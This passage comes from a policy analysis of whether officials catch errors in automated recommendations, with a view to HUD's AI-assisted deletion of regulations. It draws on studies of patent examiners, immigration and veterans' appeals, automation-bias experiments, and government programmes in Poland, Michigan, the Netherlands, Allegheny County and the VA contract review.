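Examiners granted 68 per cent of applications overall, so a rise of 18.6 points is large. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, using almost 1.2 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would not have shown that time was the cause, because those who win promotions may have been more generous from the start. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group more or less at random, so a promotion should not bring an examiner easier work. To check this, the researchers looked at two things examiners can't influence, the applicant's size and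 whether it had already applied in Europe or Japan. Neither changed much when examiners were promoted.

A promoted examiner has also been in the job longer. Because examiners wait different lengths of time for promotion, the researchers could estimate the effects of promotion and experience separately, which reduced the rise between GS-7 and GS-14 to 10.3 points. The timing also suggests that the shorter allowance mattered. Grant rates jumped at promotion and later fell among examiners who stayed at the same grade. By the ninth year at GS-14, they were more than 5 points lower than just after the promotion. Grant rates did not climb when examiners got pay rises within a grade, which come with no cut in review time. The researchers suggest that examiners gradually learn to prepare better rejections, but the next promotion takes away some of the time they need to do so.

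Lighter supervision could also explain part of the rise in grant rates. Examiners gain the right to sign some decisions alone at the second GS-13 step, and all of them at GS-14. Grant rates also rose at the lower grades, where the formal rules on supervision stay the same, although supervisors may have informally checked less. Frakes and Wasserman's main reply is that rejections for obviousness declined most. These take longer than other rejections because an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of rejections that rested on obviousness fell by 5 percentage points, against an average of 45 per cent. That fits a shortage of time, though an examiner who was slacking might also drop the hardest work first.

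The evidence that examiners searched less is weaker. Examiners supplied about 55 per cent of the prior art cited in the average issued patent, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, but by only 2 once the researchers accounted for experience. They acknowledge that the share is a crude measure of effort, and it leaves out every application that did not become a patent.

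To check the quality of the extra patents, the researchers looked at about 172,000 U.S. patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Both offices allowed 44 per cent of these inventions. The rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents that an examiner had granted at GS-14 than for those granted at GS-7. The added patents must therefore have been weaker than average, although the comparison can't show which of them were invalid.

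Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours as those at the GS-7 pay grade. They based that range on the larger of their two estimates of the rise in grant rates. By their rough calculation, the savings on later lawsuits would more than pay for the extra hours.

Time pressure led examiners to grant more patents, rather than just make more mistakes in both directions, because the law treats an application as patentable until the examiner gives reasons why it isn't. An examiner who runs out of time before finding any has to grant the patent, and a grant needs almost no explanation. HUD's spreadsheet also made it quicker to accept a deletion than to reject one, so reviewers with less time would tend to agree with the software more often. If keeping a section had been quicker, the same pressure might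 have led them to keep some that should have been deleted.

A HUD reviewer looks for another statute that would defeat the flag, much as a patent examiner looks for an earlier document that would defeat an application. If either stops searching before finding one, the default decision stands.

The patent study is good evidence that time limits can change what conscientious officials decide, even when the limits look generous, but its figures can't be used to predict results at HUD. Even at GS-14, an examiner of compound tools had ten hours per application, while HUD's reviewers may have had well under one hour per section. An average section is also much easier to read than a patent application.

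### The immigration appeals reform

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Department of Justice, reviews the decisions of immigration judges. In 1999, faced with a sharp rise in cases, the department allowed a single member to affirm some decisions without writing an opinion. In the rule, published in the Federal Register (1999), the department assumed that in many appeals one member could "reliably determine" that the judge had reached the correct result. According to testimony from AILA, the association of American immigration lawyers, the result had to be correct, any errors had to be harmless, and the appeal had to be either plainly decided by existing precedent or too insubstantial to need three members.

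The Department of Justice's rule *Board of Immigration Appeals* (2002) sent many more cases to single Board members to reduce delays. According to a summary of the American Bar Association's *Seeking Meaningful Review* (2003), the Board had already issued thousands of single-member decisions before the rule was final, and most of them affirmed the ruling under appeal without an opinion.

AILA reported that these affirmances rose from 10 per cent of the Board's decisions to more than 50 per cent, starting immediately after the department proposed the new rules. Over the same period, the share of decisions in the immigrant's favour fell from one in four to one in ten, or about 150 fewer in every 1,000 appeals.

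Critics concluded that members were approving decisions without reading the files properly. AILA argued that single-member review encouraged rubber-stamping, because members had case-processing guidelines to meet and could affirm a decision without an opinion much faster than they could write one. The American Immigration Council found it "difficult to believe" that members deciding so many appeals were carefully checking whether each one met the conditions. The Department of Justice replied that every appeal received "the necessary time and consideration to ensure fairness", and that some single-member decisions were quite detailed.

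The incentive was real, and it resembles the one patent examiners face. But we can't tell from the fall in success rates how many of those 150 immigrants should have won. If the Board began by clearing weak appeals from its backlog, the success rate would have dropped even with perfect review. Attorney General John Ashcroft also cut the Board from 23 members to 11. If the members who left were more sympathetic to immigrants, their departure would have changed outcomes too.

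Later figures have the same problem. Giza (2018), in *The Dangers of “Streamlining” Immigration*, reports that only 7 per cent of single-member decisions between 2004 and 2006 favoured the immigrant. A screening panel assigned cases to single members or panels of three, and was supposed to send the harder ones to the panels of three. One would expect a low success rate if the screening worked, but also if the single members were careless.

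Federal court challenges to the Board's decisions surged in the years after the reform. Worse decisions are one possible explanation, but a Board that decides more cases, and more of them against immigrants, would face more challenges even if it made no more mistakes than before. Immigrants who receive no reasons may also be more inclined to ask a court for some.

The courts did find individual mistakes. In the case of a refugee named Smriko, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a Board member had acted arbitrarily by affirming without an opinion. The appeal raised the question of whether refugees lose their refugee status when they become permanent residents. The ruling shows that a case unsuitable for this treatment got through the screening, but not how often this happened.

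The regulation fixed the wording of an affirmance without opinion, so the order read the same whether the member had spent three hours or three minutes on the file. The word AGREE in HUD's spreadsheet also doesn't show how long the reviewer spent.

### A second check on veterans' appeals

An agency worried about hurried decisions might appoint a second group to check some of them. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, did this for years. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) studied the results in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, using records of nearly 600,000 cases.

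The Board randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions and sent them to a team of full-time staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the Board issued the decision. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should otherwise have been alike, so if the checks worked, a smaller share of the reviewed decisions should have been overturned. Ho and colleagues found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

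They attribute this mainly to what the team was measuring. The Board reported an "accuracy rate" of 91 to 95 per cent to Congress, and such measures affected its funding, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). The Board counted errors very leniently, which kept the rate high but left many errors uncorrected. David Ames, a co-author who had once run the reviews, said that talented attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

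The method had changed little in this respect by the time Elizabeth Curda of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it to a House subcommittee. According to her testimony, *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda 2023), the attorneys looked only for "undebatable" errors. The judge heard about an error only if most of the team and its chief agreed that it was one, and could then choose not to correct it.

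The Board showed this restraint because it wanted to respect its judges' independence. But a similar standard would be nearly useless for many deletion flags, since a checker looking only for undebatable errors would pass most of the hard cases. HUD could then truthfully report very high accuracy while repealing sections it should have kept.

When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as free of error, the court sent nearly three-quarters back to the Board. The random comparison is much better evidence that the checks failed, because veterans and their lawyers choose which decisions to appeal. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) warns that appeals can give a misleading sample of an agency's work for this reason. Courts also often returned cases because the Board had explained itself badly, according to Curda, so a returned case was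 not necessarily one that the veteran should have won.

The Board's accuracy rate also seems to have been a poor measure of how haste affected its decisions. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* reports that the Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, an increase of 62 per cent, and still claimed 94 per cent accuracy. The quality of its decisions may have held up, but the Board would have had trouble telling because its measure ignored debatable errors.

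The Social Security Administration dealt with haste more directly. In 2013, as part of an effort to improve decision quality, it limited each disability judge to 960 decisions a year, Ho, Marcus and Ray report. A judge who reaches that limit in a 1,500-hour work year has about 94 minutes per case. An agency reviewing flags could set a similar limit for each reviewer, but it would first need to know how long a proper check takes.

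Errors can also remain after reviewers have found them. VA OIG, the inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs, examined a separate programme of quality reviews for benefit claims. It estimated that staff never corrected 810 of 4,400 errors the reviewers had identified.

### From single cases to whole rules

These officials decided one person's case, or one invention, at a time, but a wrong repeal affects everyone the section covers. An agency might accept a 2 per cent error rate in individual benefit decisions and leave those who lose out to appeal. It is harder to accept the same rate for sections on which thousands of tenants depend, so hurried review looks worse for rules than for individual cases.

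During public comment, lawyers for large lenders will probably catch what staff missed in a section those lenders use every day, so the evidence from patents and immigration may exaggerate the danger of a quick staff check. But an immigrant or a veteran who loses a case receives a decision and knows there is something to appeal, while tenants get no letter when HUD proposes to repeal a rule that protects them. For an obscure section whose beneficiaries don't read the Federal Register, public comment may offer less protection than an individual appeal.

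A wrongly granted patent is the closest parallel to a wrong repeal of this kind. The applicant is pleased, and the competitors it will harm may not know about it yet. Courts can invalidate the patent later, but only a small fraction of patents reach court.

Rule reviewers have one advantage over officials who decide unrelated cases. If 40 sections rest on the same statute, a reviewer can read it once and apply what she learns to all of them, which could bring the average check well below two hours. But if she misreads the statute, or never learns of a later one, she may approve 40 wrong deletions instead of one.

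## Whether people catch errors in automated advice: the experiments

A reviewer with plenty of time can still agree with a wrong flag. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers had documented automation bias in aviation long before language models. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues did much of the early work in the 1990s. They described people using automated advice instead of looking carefully at the information themselves.

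Psychologists divide the resulting errors into two kinds. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, and failing to act because the system gave no warning is an error of omission. A HUD reviewer makes an error of commission if she agrees to delete a section that a statute requires, and an error of omission if she passes over an obsolete section because SweetREX recommended keeping it. The catch rate and most of the experiments cover only errors of commission.

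People can also distrust a system too much. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for rejecting automated advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the advice is better. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overriding a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. An official with the same tendency would keep obsolete rules that the software had correctly flagged. That is usually a less serious mistake than deleting a rule people need, but it would waste much of the work.

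### Following wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

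| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted for differences between participants) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

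The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often both groups followed wrong advice, because they include rounds in which the AI was correct, about half the total. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about one time in twelve, and members of the public almost one time in five.

The experiment is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because its count of people who rejected correct advice seems to include some who rejected nothing. On these figures, rejecting correct advice was by far the more common mistake in both groups. But the cadets played about 520 easy rounds with AI advice, almost exactly the 516 on which the percentages are based, so the total must include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who identified a plane correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer was apparently counted as rejecting correct advice, because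 the cadet had not switched. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

More cadets missed the error than the 8.3 per cent who switched to the wrong answer. Some would have misidentified the plane before they saw the wrong advice, then kept their answer because the AI agreed. The practice results allow a rough correction. If 77 per cent of cadets were right at first and 8 per cent then switched to the wrong answer, about 69 per cent ended up right despite wrong advice. The same calculation for the public gives 34 per cent. These estimates could be some way off, since the practice rounds had no time limit and the real ones allowed ten seconds at most.

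The public's low figure probably reflects the difficulty of the task as much as trust in AI. A score of 52 per cent on a question with two possible answers is barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own guess to the AI's. An official checking a flag on an unfamiliar programme might be in much the same position.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and lessons on AI helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also more sceptical of AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people, while the reverse was true of the public. But once the researchers accounted for which group each person was in, none of attitudes to AI, knowledge of it or practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. The public also took the survey in 2022,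 three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers told them the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told it was still being tested. The difference is sensible if the descriptions are true, but an agency that oversells its software to reviewers could make them less likely to question it.

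### Changing recommendations without improving them

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, give a good reason to doubt that a reviewer who often overrules the software is checking it properly. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school pupils had scored on a maths test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles, with facts such as the pupil's favourite subject and family background, and chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. Some had to accept the estimate, while the other 184 found it already filled in and could change it.

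Participants who could change the estimates did so 63 per cent of the time, so they were not rubber-stamping them. But their predictions were slightly worse, missing the true result by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who could change nothing. If they had been able to tell good estimates from bad ones, their changes should have produced some improvement.

Participants helped least with the worst estimates. Sele and Chugunova classed an estimate as a large error if it missed the pupil's true result by at least 26 points. Participants changed 60 per cent of these estimates and 64 per cent of the rest. When they changed an estimate with a large error, they moved it by 9.6 points on average, compared with 11.3 points for other estimates.

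This result probably reflects the information the participants had more than their effort. They were given the same facts as the model, and nothing in a profile showed that a particular pupil had done unexpectedly well. They also received no feedback that might have helped them improve. A HUD reviewer who sees only the statutes given to the software is in the same position when the software has missed one, because she has no more reason to question the resulting flag than the sound ones.

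The 60 per cent is therefore not a catch rate, because moving an estimate a few points in the wrong direction also counted as a change. The same problem would arise with a spreadsheet of flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong and staff reverse 100 flags more or less at random. Only about 10 of those reversals will be of wrong flags, so the catch rate is 10 per cent, and staff will also have kept about 90 sections that the software was right to flag. A supervisor who saw only the number of reversals might think staff had caught all the errors.

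Sele and Chugunova also found no sign of algorithm aversion. Participants chose between estimates from a model and from other people, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Among those who had to accept the estimates unchanged, 66 per cent chose the model. The share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could change the estimates. These participants were also more confident in their final predictions, which were slightly less accurate. This fits Green's worry that human oversight makes people more comfortable with an algorithm without improving its results.

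### Professionals with a score in front of them

Students and survey participants may not represent officials who know their work well. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied admissions officers making real decisions at a selective American university, which received 19,545 applications in its 2022 regular admissions round. They built two similarly accurate programs that rated each applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10. The officers saw one of the two ratings, chosen at random, along with each application.

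The programs gave different ratings to 73 per cent of applicants, so for these 14,305 people chance decided whether the officers saw the higher or the lower rating. The university admitted about 4.4 per cent of applicants when officers saw the higher rating and 4.0 per cent when they saw the lower one. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and it should have been larger if the officers had simply deferred to the software.

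The result is only partly reassuring. Lee and colleagues can rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but only 4 in 100 applicants get in, so one extra point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment also can't show whether the officers weighed the ratings sensibly or gave them little attention. It can't produce a catch rate either, because there is no correct list of whom a university should admit.

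The officers also worked under very different conditions from HUD's reviewers. They could use essays, recommendation letters and their own experience. The university presented the rating as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and did not admit or reject anyone on the rating alone. Officers could ignore the rating, while HUD's reviewers had to respond to every finding.

Studies of courts suggest that professionals often limit the influence of risk scores, though not always for the better. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which giving judges a risk score before trial made little overall difference to their decisions. In Virginia, judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores, but they were lenient with young defendants despite high scores and used the scores less over time. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) cites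 research on courts and online newsrooms in which managers praised new software while staff worked around it. If reviewers did the same, an agency would learn little about how often they catch errors.

Survey experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, also found no general automation bias. In the first two experiments, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. One experiment found that people were readier to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source, but this effect varied between experiments.

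### Why the results differ

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "automation bias" in two ways. In the Dutch experiments it meant trusting an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice. Kahn and colleagues counted how often people followed an AI that was wrong. People who often follow bad advice, whether it comes from an AI or a human, can show no bias on the first measure but a serious problem on the second. The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, and the Swiss participants were equally likely to alter an estimate from either source. An agency still needs to know how often its staff accept wrong advice from an AI, even if they would accept the same advice from a colleague.

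People's existing beliefs also affect whether they accept automated advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed the algorithm more when it rated Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. In effect, they accepted advice that fitted their prejudices. Something similar could happen in a review of regulations, even where race is not involved. An official who thinks most housing rules are pointless may be convinced at once by a recommendation to delete one, while an official who helped write the rule may reject the recommendation without reading the statute. The share of errors the agency catches would then depend partly on which official reviewed each recommendation.

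The timing of the advice also seems to matter. Agudo and colleagues had Spanish participants read witness statements in criminal cases and judge whether the defendants were guilty. In the first experiment, half of the 150 participants saw an AI assessment before giving their own judgement, and the others gave their judgement first. The AI was right in the first two cases. In the third it contradicted all seven witnesses, though two of them were somewhat ambiguous. Across two experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy, and reduced it more when people saw the advice before making their own judgement.

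One likely explanation is anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. This may also explain why earlier experiments had such varied results. In one that Agudo and colleagues describe, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and could revise their own. Only a minority did. The participants had already committed to an answer, and they knew that the computer was right just 68 per cent of the time. By contrast, in a study of drug prescribing, errors rose by 56.9 per cent when the software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient.

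HUD's reviewers saw the software's YES or NO before recording a view, and DOGE gave them no error rate comparable to that 68 per cent. In both respects, they were closer to the conditions under which people follow wrong advice. The cadets, by contrast, identified each aircraft before seeing any recommendation, so the experiment may overstate how well they would catch errors in a spreadsheet already filled in with answers.

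Difficulty and expertise are harder to separate. Agudo and colleagues used ordinary people partly because earlier research had found that professionals behaved similarly in this kind of task. The difference between cadets and civilians suggests otherwise. Perhaps expertise helps when it gives someone an independent way to check the answer. A housing lawyer who remembers the right statute can reject a mistaken flag that almost anyone else would accept, but her general legal training may not help much if she has never heard of the statute.

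Officials also have more at stake than people in an experiment. The Swiss participants could earn up to 15 francs for an accurate prediction, while the cadets received a few bonus points on a course just for completing the survey. Someone whose mistake could leave tenants without protection may take more care, but may also worry about their manager or a deadline. Adensamer and colleagues cite research suggesting that staff who have little say may accept automated decisions without questioning them. However, Lee and colleagues report that child-welfare screeners in one study were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

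Having to answer for a decision could make reviewers more careful, but HUD's reviewers mainly had to justify keeping text. Kahn and colleagues note that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equally bad. A reviewer who removes a rule by accepting the software's recommendation may feel that she has merely let the process continue.

### Errors in a long list of sound flags

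In most of these experiments the advice was wrong far more often than an agency would tolerate. The cadets received wrong advice about half the time, and the Spanish participants in one case out of three. If only 3 per cent of an agency's flags were wrong, an official who checked 100 a day would see about three wrong ones, separated by dozens of correct ones. By the second week she would have good reason to trust the software, which would make the next wrong flag harder to notice.

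Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed wrong advice significantly more often when the system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Adensamer and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which participants used a system that diagnosed faults. After working well for a while, the system began to give some faulty recommendations, which participants were supposed to identify. Every participant was complacent to some degree, which the researchers attributed to how participants gathered information. The most complacent participants also followed wrong advice.

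Better software could therefore lower the catch rate and still leave fewer mistakes. In a hypothetical case, staff catch 60 of 100 wrong flags, so 40 mistaken deletions go forward. If an improved version produces only 20 wrong flags and staff, now more trusting, catch 30 per cent of them, 14 go forward. An agency shouldn't assume that the catch rate for one version of its software applies to the next. It also shouldn't reject an improvement just because staff have become less vigilant, unless the mistakes they now miss are much more serious.

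Preset answers are another feature of bulk review. In the Swiss experiment, the estimates were already filled in, but participants mostly didn't accept them without thinking, although Sele and Chugunova had expected the preset to make that easy. Participants could enter a different number without explaining it, and they could earn money from a better prediction. The experiment shows that people will override a preset answer when doing so takes little effort. It didn't test what they do when overriding takes an hour, as it could at HUD.

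People also depart from defaults unevenly. Kentucky gave its judges a recommended bail decision based on a risk score. According to research summarised by Lee and colleagues, judges were more likely to override it with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, and these overrides increased racial disparities in pretrial detention. An agency that counts overrides as proof of careful review could miss similar unevenness among its own staff, for instance if they save sections with well-organised defenders and accept the AI's recommendations for the rest.

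Agudo and colleagues report that prison officials in Catalonia change only 3.2 per cent of the risk ratings that a system called RisCanvi gives to inmates. Fewer than one in five of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures may reflect very poor checking, but the 3.2 per cent covers all ratings, and the officials may have been right to agree with most of them, for example if the system correctly rated many inmates as low risk. To calculate a catch rate, someone would have to work out which ratings the officials should have changed at the time.

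The experiments were also short. The cadets had ten rounds, the Swiss participants had 20 profiles, and the Spanish participants in the first experiment had three cases. The cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes. If ten people had shared HUD's 1,083 sections equally, each would have had about 108, and DOGE's plan would have required far more. Reviewers might get bored and start agreeing by habit. They might also improve with practice, as patent examiners seemed to when they stayed at the same grade. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger by the hundredth section.

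Finally, the participants mostly reacted to a number or a one-word verdict, while SweetREX gave written reasons. Reasons can help reviewers if they point to something reviewers can check, such as the wording of a statute. But Green noted that they can also make people trust wrong recommendations more. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found this risk in explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. A two-line reason for deleting a section could easily be simplistic, and a full legal analysis would be hard to follow.

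### No catch rate for regulatory review

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that automation bias is hard to prove in practice because the correct outcome of many decisions is difficult or impossible to establish. In the aircraft experiment, the researchers knew which side each plane belonged to. An agency can be nearly as certain about whether a citation is broken. It can also usually determine whether a statute requires a section, though its lawyers may need time to agree. But if the software flags a section as costing more than it is worth, two careful officials may reach opposite conclusions, and there may be no agreed answer to show whether either of them caught an error.

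Even for flags with a clear right answer, these experiments don't support a range that an agency could use for planning. By a rough estimate, 69 per cent of the cadets and 34 per cent of the public ended up with the right answer after wrong advice, but HUD's reviewers could fall outside that range. Experienced housing lawyers with two hours per flag might do much better than the cadets, while tired officials with four minutes per flag, checking software that is nearly always right, might do worse than the public.

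An agency that relied on staff to catch nearly every error would be assuming that they do much better than the people in these experiments. If 100 flags on a list were wrong, reviewers who did as well as the cadets would let 31 mistaken deletions through, and reviewers who did as well as the public would let through 66. The cadets also had everything they needed in the picture in front of them, whereas a HUD reviewer may have to find a statute that isn't in the spreadsheet.

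## Government programmes in which staff were meant to check the computer

Unlike people in an experiment, officials at work can often open a file or phone a colleague. Several governments have relied on them to correct software's mistakes. Most documented results are poor, although call screeners in one Pennsylvania county did fairly well.

### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Poland began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential". A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software calculated a profile that determined what help the person could apply for. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, about 2 per cent of people were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that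 about a third of unemployed people lost access to most programmes and that nobody could appeal against a profile. The clerk was therefore almost the only person who could correct a mistake.

Clerks could accept or reject the software's result, but early statistics suggest that they rejected just under 1 in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The labour ministry wanted staff to have the final say and job centres to make more uniform decisions, but these aims were hard to combine.

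*How Context Matters*, a study of how staff oversaw the Polish system, argues that earlier research on such checks focused on people's cognitive limits. It also considers policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself. The clerks' explanations support that broader view. Teaching clerks about automation bias doesn't address the problem when they already suspect that a profile is wrong but have a queue of people waiting.

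Pressure to end the system came largely from outside the job centres. The data protection authority, the ombudsman, campaign groups and trade unions raised concerns. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, rather than the ministry, had to set the rules on the data used for profiling. The government had scrapped the system by December 2019.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rare comparison between decisions that software made alone and decisions in which staff took some part. In October 2013 the agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' statements with employers' records. When the two didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the claimant no longer used. It could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. After a fraud finding, the agency demanded the money back,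 plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

Claimants and their lawyers challenged these findings, including in a 2015 federal lawsuit, and the agency eventually reviewed its decisions from October 2013 to August 2015. Robert Charette reported the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Green cites the article as evidence of high error rates in welfare algorithms.

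| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of some of the fully automated findings had put their error rate even higher, at 93 per cent.

The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so the comparison does not show that staff halved the error rate. Staff may, for example, have handled more of the cases in which claimants had replied, and so had more evidence. The category "some human involvement" is also broad, since an employee might have investigated the whole claim or dealt with only one step.

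The 44 per cent doesn't give the catch rate either, because it covers only the cases that ended in a finding of fraud. Suppose staff began with 100 suspicions, of which 85 were wrong, as in the automated group. If they confirmed the 15 correct ones and 12 of the wrong ones, 44 per cent of their findings would be wrong, yet they would have caught 86 per cent of the errors. If instead only 44 of the 100 suspicions were wrong and staff approved everything, 44 per cent of their findings would still be wrong, but they would have caught none of the errors.

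The comparison does show that staff involvement was a weak safeguard. Nearly 10,000 of the findings in which staff took part were wrong. An agency that reported only that an employee had handled each of these cases would have badly misled claimants about how well they were protected from wrong findings.

### Dutch childcare benefits

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefits by risk, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. The officials were not told why an application had scored highly (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021).

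For several years, one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official who saw that this was why a file had been flagged might have questioned it. Officials were not shown the reason, so they could only search the file for something wrong. Under the rules of the time, a small fault in the paperwork could cost a family a whole year's benefit. An official who found a missing signature might easily have thought that the flag was justified.

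It is unclear how often officials cleared the families that the model had selected. The model did not cause all the harm. Many families came under suspicion through separate investigations of childcare agencies, and the repayment rules turned minor mistakes into large debts. Parents, a lawyer, journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal over several years. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the use of nationality had been discriminatory, and the government resigned over the wider affair in January 2021.

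### Allegheny County's call screeners

The child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also gave its staff scores without reasons, but with better results. Its call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to predict whether a child would be taken into care or reported again, and displayed a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of being taken into care was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a screener who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

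A fault then made some of the scores wrong. For example, the tool's database queries sometimes returned zeros for families that did have a record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores that screeners had seen. The fault created a natural experiment, since nobody could ethically have shown screeners false scores on purpose. The researchers studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

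| What the screener saw | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label that should not have appeared | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other scores of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Screeners were about twice as likely to investigate a case with a middling displayed score if the score should have been higher, so they were not simply obeying the tool. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of these cases, compared with 15 per cent of other investigated cases with similar displayed scores. This suggests the screeners had often picked out families who needed help.

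They did less well when the score was too high. They overruled 43 per cent of the mistaken "mandatory" labels and followed the other 57 per cent. Some of the decisions to follow the label may have been right, since a family with a wrong score could still need an investigation because of what the caller had said. But below the top range of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners corrected scores that were too high. Scores that are too high are the errors most like a wrong deletion flag, because in both cases the software recommends an action that it shouldn't.

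The screeners did take the tool into account to some extent. After it arrived, they still investigated about 45 per cent of all reports, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71 per cent of the cases that deserved the "mandatory" label, up from 58 per cent.

Screeners could still listen to the caller and look up the family's records themselves. Those records held the correct information even when the tool had turned it into a zero. A screener who saw several earlier reports about the same child had enough reason to investigate, even without noticing that the score was wrong. These screeners had also learned to make such decisions before the tool existed, and they had time to look at the records.

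De-Arteaga and colleagues say they can't tell which of these conditions mattered most, and they wonder whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. An explanation beside each score might have exposed the fault, or persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records. Many of the errors were small, and some differences arose because a family's information had changed by the time the researchers recalculated the score. The study is good evidence that officials can correct software in real work, but it doesn't show that they catch nearly all of its errors.

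### Contract reviews at Veterans Affairs

Two American cases from the spring of 2025 are closer to HUD's spreadsheet, because in both a language model judged a long list of items and officials were under pressure to cut. In the first, DOGE sent Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). ProPublica (2025) reported that he started on 17 March and wrote a tool for reviewing contracts the next day. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Lavingia said that nobody could review them by hand in that time.

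The tool gave an older OpenAI model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract. The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without them. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

Some of the reasons were poor enough to alert a careful reader. In one case the model found none of the relevant details, so it treated the contract as administrative support and marked it as munchable. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. Lavingia had changed the instructions in response to earlier errors, but ProPublica found that every change dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. The changes therefore pushed it towards recommending more cuts.

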